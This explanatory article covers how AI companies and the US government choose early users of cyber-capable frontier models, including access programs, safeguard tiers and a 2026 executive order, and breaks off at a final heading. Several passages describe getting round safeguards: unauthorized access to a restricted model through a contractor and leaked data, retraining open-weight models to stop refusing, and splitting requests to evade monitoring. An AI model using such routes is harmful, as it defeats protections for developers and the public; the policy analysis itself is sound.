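# Governments deciding who receives early access to newly released frontier AI models

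## What does it mean to decide who gets a new AI model first?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that has trained one can let a few organizations use it weeks or months before opening it to the public. *Early access* is the use of a model by selected people or organizations before general release. *Access allocation* is deciding who gets early access, in what order, for how long and on what conditions. AI companies long made these decisions alone, but in 2026 the US government began to take part. Fortune (2026) reported that in June of that year OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at first opened its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners", and did so at the government's request.

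Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Four hundred hospitals run one vendor's patient-records system, and its code contains an unnoticed mistake that lets an outsider log in without a password. The model can find this mistake in an afternoon. The vendor and a criminal gang would both want the model on the day it is ready, the vendor to repair the code and the gang to lock hospitals out of their own records and demand money.

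### How a developer switches users on and off

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turn a user's request into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls or approves. An engineer at the hospital vendor types a request into an app, or the vendor's own program sends one through an API, which lets one piece of software use another. The request goes over the internet to a data center, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back.

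A developer can allocate access to a model because each request comes from an account, which the server can check against a list before running the model. The developer can therefore add a vendor on Monday and remove it on Friday. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, an operator in this arrangement can monitor users, throttle them, revoke their access, patch the model and retire it. The developer can also cut off everyone at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, and the company disabled both for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

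Governments can control who gets an open-weight model only until the developer releases its weights, because anyone can then download them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models that no outside user can access, through apps and APIs, to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. After the weights are released, users can run the model on their own machines, with no account for the developer to check. Websites that host the files can take them down, which hinders casual users, but a determined user can keep a copy or find another. Users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model until it stops refusing requests. If the hospital model were open-weight, the gang could get it as soon as the vendor did, and no one could take it back later.

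A company can keep its model's weights closed for as long as it likes and still lose control of the model's capabilities within a year. Someone could steal the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. More often, other developers catch up. A mid-2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the best open-weight models tested matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

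### From the developer's own staff to the public

A new closed model usually passes through four stages, although they overlap and a developer can skip some.

Access begins with internal use, when the developer's staff work with the model before anyone else does. In the hospital case, they might run it on a test copy of the records system. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, for several weeks before announcing it on April 7, 2026.

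Government testing often comes next. By May 2026, five developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examine their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a voluntary government preview of up to 30 days. Testers might measure how many hospital systems the model can break into and how easily a user can bypass its safeguards with prompts.

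The developer then gives access to selected partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more followed in June, this time including healthcare organizations. Opening a model to successively larger groups is called a *staged release*. The practice predates the current worry about hacking. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defense think tank.

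The general public gets access last, and may get a different model from the one the partners had. Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. Nine weeks after announcing it, the company gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards.

### Four choices in every allocation

The most visible choice is who receives the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for developers on giving defenders an advantage, proposes judging candidates by their ability to use the model securily and by how much depends on them. The hospital vendor does well on both counts, and one repair protects four hundred hospitals. A small rural hospital is critical to its patients but may employ nobody who can read the code. Giving it the model would achieve little unless someone else did the work, so a list that maximizes protection could leave out most of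 the places it is meant to protect. Any such list also leaves out most of those who need access. When Anthropic's program had grown to roughly 200 organizations, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools.

The order of access matters even among people with good intentions. If all four hundred hospitals get the model at the same time as the vendor, four hundred teams may learn of the password flaw before a repair exists. They can do little about it except disconnect the system, and each extra person who knows might leak it. Letting the vendor go first avoids that, but it requires trusting the vendor to repair the flaw quickly. Government has a place in the queue too, and RUSI describes the arrangement in the executive order as a "preview before the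 preview".

*How long* early access should last depends on what users have to finish in that time. Two weeks might be enough for the vendor to write a fix but far too little for every hospital to install it. The defenders' *head start* is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' first use of a comparable one. It can differ from the length of early access because the developer controls only when its own model becomes widely available, not when rivals' models do. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

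The last choice is *which safeguards* to keep or remove, and it makes access a matter of degree. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for everyone, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for possible misuse. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, an older, less capable model answered it. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had the cyber safeguards removed. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones. A hospital clerk using the public form to draft letters would notice no difference, but the vendor's security team would trigger the classifiers as soon as it tried to prove that the login flaw is real.

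A developer keeps control after lifting a safeguard. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has sorted security professionals into three tiers of access since October 2026. Approved users must still follow the company's usage policy, and the company may narrow or withdraw their access.

Decisions about who gets access to a model, when, and with what safeguards affect one another. A developer that trusts its safeguards can release a model to the public sooner, because classifiers restrict access to the dangerous capabilities. Without such safeguards, it has to limit the model to a few recipients and make everyone else wait longer.

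### Licensing, testing and permanent limits

Allocation is easy to confuse with other government decisions about AI models, such as licensing a developer, which determines whether a company may build or release a model at all. A regulator could approve the hospital model for sale without deciding whether the vendor gets it a month before everyone else. If the regulator refused approval, there would be no access to allocate.

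Testing access lets evaluators measure a model's risks. Finding that the hospital model can break into records systems does not fix any hospital's systems. RUSI distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and defenders, and notes that even the evaluators have no agreed standard for "adequate" access. Access granted for testing can also become control over who has to wait for the model. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht argues that officials who see a model before its release will realize they can also delay it, for example by running the tests slowly.

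A permanent limit is a restriction with no planned end, such as a refusal to help anyone build a biological weapon. Allocation in the strict sense is temporary, and those outside the list will get the model later. The two can be hard to separate, because a capability can stay limited to those on a list after the model itself has gone public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, says that many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models, while security teams can apply for fuller capabilities through Mythos 5.2. A member of the public who wants to probe the hospital system for flaws is therefore still waiting for that capability after the general release.

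### The same skill finds the flaw for the owner and the intruder

Decisions about early access became urgent because of the models' cyber capability. To find the password mistake, the model reads the login code, guesses where it might fail, and writes a small test that shows the failure happening. It takes the same steps whether the vendor or the gang is asking. The vendor then writes a repair, while the gang writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that such a test gives a defender evidence that a bug matters and a reason to fix it first. An attacker can use the same test as a start on the exploit.

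Skills and tools that can be used for both good and harm are called *dual-use*, and this can be true of a single request to an AI model. "Find the weaknesses in this login code" is worded the same whether it comes from the software's vendor or a criminal gang, so a safeguard that checks only the wording must block both or allow both. To tell them apart, the developer has to know something about who is asking, which leads to a list of approved users.

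After the flaw is discovered, the vendor has to confirm it, repair it without breaking anything else, and ship the new version, and then every hospital has to install it, while the gang needs only one hospital that hasn't. Pesoli and colleagues expect AI to make suspected flaws easy to find, so that checking and repairing them becomes the bottleneck. They also warn against assuming that attacks will become easier at the same rate, because turning a flaw into a reliable break-in takes much more work. In 2024 one broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways into an iPhone, provided that they worked and were sold to it exclusively.

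The dual-use problem is old, and automated tools have searched for software flaws for decades. In 2026, models became able to do much more of this work without an expert. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. AISI counted the advances of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both tested that April, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview before comparable capabilities were available to other firms and researchers.

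### The basic case for and the basic case against

The argument for allocation is that it gives defenders a head start. If the vendor and the gang get the hospital model on the same morning, the gang will probably finish first because it has less to do. If the vendor gets it six weeks earlier, the repair can be in place at most hospitals before the gang makes its first request. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this strategy "differential access", in which developers shape who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain the advantage. Its supporters also argue against keeping the model from everyone, since attackers may steal, build or download a similar model while the hospitals' defenders have nothing.

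But suppose a second, smaller vendor is not on the list, and its records system, which runs in clinics across East Africa, has a similar flaw. It must wait for access, and it had no part in drawing up the list. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), written from an African standpoint, stresses that no policy adopted in Nairobi or Pretoria can change such a decision by a US company. If the gang has to wait just as long, the small vendor may have lost customers, but it has not fallen behind the attackers. The danger comes if the restriction fails early and a comparable model circulates freely. The gang can then use it the same day without anyone's approval, and the small vendor starts looking for the flaw with no head start.

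## How do AI companies choose their own early users?

The best-known early case of a company holding back a model is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, while a few research institutions studied the full model. It released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI used the delay to learn whether GPT-2 was dangerous. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already believed that their newest models would be dangerous if misused, and they wanted chosen users to repair software before everyone else got access.

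### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself picked the first members of Project Glasswing. The partners it named in April 2026 were Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, Amazon Web Services, Google, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. About 40 other members brought the total to about 50.

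Members received Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, probe compiled programs without the source code, secure individual devices, and run mock attacks (penetration tests). Members were to share what they learned with one another as much as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

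Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover members' initial usage, or about $2 million per organization if the first 50 had shared them equally. The $100 million is based on Anthropic's own prices, so the credits probably cost the company less to provide. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (short chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated.

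Anthropic invited open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely shared code, to apply for access through a separate program called Claude for Open Source. It also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The money may have helped as much as the model, since a volunteer who receives fifty new bug reports needs hours to read them. By August, open-source projects could also ask a fund called 0xDAF for help with repairs, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*.

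In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said that a successful attack on the added organizations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A vendor whose records system runs in four hundred hospitals would probably fall short of that number. The criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with each place on the list, but it favors very large organizations.

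Applicants spent the two months after the April launch lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

### Unapproved users on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They had gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model.

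*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts, from Bloomberg's reporting, how the users reached the model. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, which gave the group part of the access it needed. The group then guessed where the model was located online, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models.

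Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its own systems were affected, according to Tech Brew (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group was not using the model for cybersecurity, and that the source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

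"Leaked" is slightly misleading here. The group reportedly used the model where it was running, which is different from copying its weights, so Anthropic could still hope to find out how the group got in and cut off its access. But according to the source, the group still had access two weeks later. Monitoring for misuse may not help much in such a case, because people who ask for nothing suspicious are hard to detect.

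David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". The list had only about 40 companies, but thousands of their employees probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but he was guessing from how easily the forum group got in. His point about the number of people with access is stronger. Enlarging any such program makes it riskier, since each new member brings its own staff and contractors. A short list has drawbacks too. Tech Brew pointed out that the forum group had Mythos before CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defense.

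### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI had begun with an application process two months before Glasswing. On February 5, 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber and announced $10 million in grants for use of its models, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an article written by an AI model. The program accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk.

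To join OpenAI's cybersecurity program, an individual goes through a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks, the banking term for verifying who clients are, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A company can instead request access for its whole team. OpenAI started with automated identity verification and later added further tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they work in cyber defense, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

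On the company form, an organization states who it is, what its relationship to OpenAI is, and how it plans to use the program. These answers become part of its contract with OpenAI, which OpenAI can enforce if the company claims to be testing its own software but is doing something else. An ID check alone wouldn't allow this, because it establishes who someone is but not what they intend to do.

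An account can also be stolen after the applicant has been checked. Since September 1, individual members have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic key held on a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Members who don't comply keep access to ChatGPT but lose the extra capabilities.

The program is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In security jargon, a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it with permission. Approval applies to a particular OpenAI organization or workspace, and to the intended project if the customer connects its own software to the model. An engineer at the same company who uses a different account may therefore get ordinary refusals.

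OpenAI gives approved users a variant of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which Axios says defenders could use to hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse engineer attacks. Participants in the program include the security firms SpecterOps and Zscaler and the bank US Bank. OpenAI also gave an earlier variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and UK government testing bodies, but only for testing.

### Fable and Mythos

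The name "Mythos" covers several models, and some accounts mix them up. Mythos Preview, released in April, had no public counterpart, and it was the model the forum group gained access to. Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, came out on June 9 as an upgrade for those who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic released two more such pairs, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September and version 5.2 of both on November 9.

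On June 2, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. But it released Fable 5 a week later. It could move this quickly partly because the first safeguards did not have to be precise. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

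The company has since tried to block less. From version 5.1, the public model may search for software flaws but not write exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Requests for penetration testing, or for scanning a compiled program when the user lacks its source code, still go to an older model. This line makes some sense because the owner of a commercial program has its source code, while an intruder often has only the compiled version. It works less well for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Together, the changes cut cyber safeguard interventions by about 60% per session for programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

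Security teams and biomedical research organizations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetted users pay the same price for it as for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is about a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview.

Fable and Mythos perform nearly the same on most work. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. The gap is larger on tests that involve security. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding benchmark, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

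### What Anthropic asks of security teams

Security teams get access to Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers that differ in what work they permit and how many people may do it.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
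| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to basic security controls, such as requiring more than a password to sign in. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organization controls, and evidence of competence. For a testing firm, that evidence might be an industry accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small firm with neither can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can supply, for example, a client reference.

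For the two upper tiers, only people on the team named in the application may use the model. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. These rules would make the April episode harder to repeat, although Anthropic does not present them as a response to it.

Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. But existing Glasswing members moved into this tier when the program expanded in October, so being chosen in April or June was still an advantage after Anthropic had published criteria for everyone else.

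Every tier prohibits certain uses, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and mass destruction of data. By default, members may work only on their own systems. If a small rural hospital hires a security firm, the firm needs a second approval. The hospital may receive finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, but it may not prompt the model or see its raw output. This gives some protection to organizations that could never pass the checks themselves.

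Open-source maintainers can now apply for Defense Access as individuals, without an institution's backing, but they need a paid Claude account.

Anthropic normally keeps records of user activity on Mythos-class models for 30 days. CMOtech UK reports that the company said it would not train new models on this data and wanted it to detect complex attacks, including ones spread over many requests. An attacker who asks for a program one harmless-looking piece at a time is hard to detect from any single request.

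Some customers are exempt from these records and can keep that exemption within the verification program. Anthropic has also been building a system in which customers store the data on infrastructure they control. Automated checks would still run, but by default the customer would do any human review. A bank has good reasons to keep its security tests private, but if someone at the bank misused the model, Anthropic would be relying on the bank to investigate itself.

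Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that offer Claude, does not yet let Anthropic's staff review automated safety flags, which the program normally requires. For now, only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the program there.

### Access for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer for access. Fable 5 sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. By August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access program it was setting up with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organizations at first. Since November, researchers have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

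People outside these early-access programs miss substantial benefits. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical success rate of 10 to 15%.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

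The case for Glasswing rests on a head start over attackers, but drug developers are not racing attackers. The case for the biology programs is that they let people with a legitimate use bypass a safeguard that may never be lifted for the public. A biologist who is turned away could therefore be at a disadvantage for years.

### What the companies gain

Axios describes selective access as "the best of both worlds" for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they can make money from hacking tools while keeping them from criminals. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Anthropic would start with companies like Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly everywhere, whether it wanted to protect as many people as possible or win the most valuable customers. The free credits fit both explanations, since they pay for urgent repairs and get security teams used to working with Claude.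 The water and power companies that joined in June and the donations to open-source groups are somewhat better evidence of a protective motive.

Three of the eleven named partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. They were early users of Mythos Preview, and other members could buy it through them. They clearly belong on a list of important software makers, but a developer that depends on them to reach customers would also find it hard to leave them out.

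A restricted release is also good publicity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and was by then vetting users for its own cyber models. Still, a company that describes a model as too dangerous to release is telling investors how capable it is. Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, just after disclosing that it had filed confidentially to go public, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). The timing may be a coincidence, since the company says it had spent several weeks preparing the expansion with its partners and the US government.

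The largest models use up computing capacity quickly, and a company that cannot serve everyone also has a commercial reason to start with a few users, whatever it thinks about safety. Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be "very high", and it still limits how much people who have passed every check can use its top models. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined. Verified researchers on the cheaper Pro plan must buy extra credits to use Mythos.

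## What process has the United States set up for choosing early users?

The US process for choosing early users grew out of agreements on testing. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give major new models to CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), before and after public release. Those earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

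The agreements covered testing but not early use. However, unnamed sources told Axios that the leading companies also wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to defenders faster, and saw cooperation as a way to avoid harsher measures. The executive order that followed in June covered both testing and early use.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency CISA 60 days to create a test for frontier models and a framework for working with their developers. The order required them to consult NIST, among others, but does not mention CAISI, which had just signed the testing agreements.

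Section 3(a) covers the test, a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. Only cyber capability counts, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

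Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the test's threshold. Developers may still learn something about the test, because the order lets agencies share assessments with them "as appropriate", and a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a benchmark that companies can use to assess their own models. But outsiders cannot check whether two similar models got the same treatment. PBS reported that Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent".

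Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and the first to receive access. The order does not define "trusted partner", but the Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

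The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so they delay defenders as well as the public. Suppose the hospital model is ready on March 1, and a rival will release a comparable one to everyone on April 10. The vendor would have a 40-day head start if it got the model immediately, but only 10 days if the government first used its full 30. The delay would matter much less if no comparable model were coming, because attackers would be waiting too. It would also matter less if the government's tests overlapped with work the developer would have done anyway, such as Anthropic's weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview.

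ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described a leaked draft of the order that would reportedly have given the government access 90 days before public release. The final order's window is much shorter, but it counts back from release to the partners, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. If a developer gave the government access 30 days before its partners, and the partners access 60 days before the public, the model would reach the public on the same day as under the draft.

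The order does not require those 60 days or set any other length for the partner stage. A developer could release a model to everyone the day after its partners got it, leaving the hospital vendor almost no time to write a fix. It could also keep the model restricted for years.

Under the order, early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not set a number of partners or criteria for choosing them, and it has no rule for what happens when the developer and the government disagree. On paper, a developer that disliked the government's choices could leave the framework, since it is voluntary.

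Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models. That disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a separate power, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models.

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that a person or company can enforce against the government in court. A vendor left off the list would therefore need another legal basis to challenge the decision.

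### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

A different part of the order, Section 2(c), gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that, among other things, make it easier to get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The tools are for public bodies at every level of government and for operators of critical infrastructure. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of these operators. No other clause names particular kinds of organizations that should get to use these models.

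This section of the order makes only a weak promise of early access. "Where appropriate" leaves the decision to officials, and CISA could meet the requirement by helping hospitals after a model's general release. The order also does not connect this section to the selection of trusted partners in section 3. CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, so they cannot oblige an AI company to serve a hospital. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the government would pay for expanded services to states and local authorities.

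The same section also directs CISA to establish or expand federal services that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools. Such services could help a rural hospital without programmers more than an account for using a new model would.

On June 5, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security professionals. The government therefore helps choose early users while also competing with others for early access, at least when computing capacity is short.

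### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) required the Treasury to work with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" by July 2. The administration announced it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it was already operating, and open-source software providers were taking part.

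A clearinghouse is useful because many people with the same model will find the same flaws. If ten hospitals and two security firms all scan the same records system, its vendor may get a dozen reports of one login mistake, each in different words. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, confirms flaws, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) reports that the clearinghouse has begun to take in and rank flaws from across industries, but gives no figures.

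If Gold Eagle works, a hospital can benefit from a frontier model without having access to it. This can make the choice of early users less important, as long as whoever has the model shares what they find.

At launch, it was unclear how private companies would join the clearinghouse or how it would protect sensitive information about flaws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). A collection of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service had warned a few days earlier that concentrating such data and model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

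The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Neither the order nor the White House announcement gives Gold Eagle a role in choosing who gets a model. But according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), an unnamed person told CNBC they expected the clearinghouse to put the White House in charge of "greenlighting" which companies could use new models. CNBC also reported, citing an unnamed source, that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners involved in future releases.

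A White House official, also unnamed, denied that the administration approves releases. The official told CNBC that any engagement with the government was voluntary and that decisions on the "timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with the order, which provides for the government to help select partners. Both accounts may be partly right if companies can refuse to take part but those that do take part need approval for each partner. In June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its GPT-5.6 Sol model at first, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The claim that companies make the decisions would be tested if a developer gave early access to a company that officials had rejected.

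### What officials have disclosed about the August framework

The framework for covered models was due on August 1. The White House said it had met the deadline, and an official told Axios that "discussions with industry about next steps" were underway, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The administration did not release the framework's text, identify the models likely to qualify or say when testing would start.

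The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed what was unclear about it in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The executive order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. It neither requires nor forbids the administration to publish the framework. Officials could therefore keep the test classified while publishing the rules for selecting partners, which seem unlikely to help a hacker. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). One of the main objections to a secret framework is that it gives incumbents an advantage.

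### What unnamed sources have disclosed

Most other public information about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Three of them told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only companies in the process would learn the details. On August 4, the White House went over the framework in staff-level meetings with companies including the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not know what the framework contained. The White House declined to comment.

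According to Axios' *Scoop*, which cites people briefed on the meetings, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The order instead ties the designation to a cyber threshold. If the sources are right, officials have either added a second, vaguer test or plan to use the benchmark to measure the risk.

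During the review, developers or officials would have to store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. The logs would make a breach like the one involving Mythos Preview in April easier to trace, but would not prevent one. Each official who needs access also adds another account that someone could misuse.

The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the 30 days. It is unclear whether this means the developer's employees, the government's or both. If it applies to the developer's staff, the company could not use the review to look for flaws in hospital software on the vendor's behalf, and defenders would find it harder to make up for the delay.

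Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the review's results more reliable, since further training can change what a model can do, but it also means the review happens when the model is nearly ready for defenders to use. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

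Accounts of how the framework treats open-weight models are hard to reconcile. The first Axios report said only that the participants had discussed them. The second said that the framework excluded open models altogether, but also that it contained a clause against reading it as a restriction on open models "once they've been released". A complete exclusion would make that clause largely redundant, but if the clause is the only exemption, officials could still ask to see an open-weight model before its release. The executive order does not settle the question, because it refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones, and in October Conner still listed the framework's coverage as unresolved.

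Whether the framework covers open-weight models affects defenders. Before publishing the weights, the developer of an open-weight model can give the hospital vendor early access, just as the developer of a closed model can. If the framework leaves open-weight models out, the government has no agreed role in arranging that head start.

### How a company gets on the list

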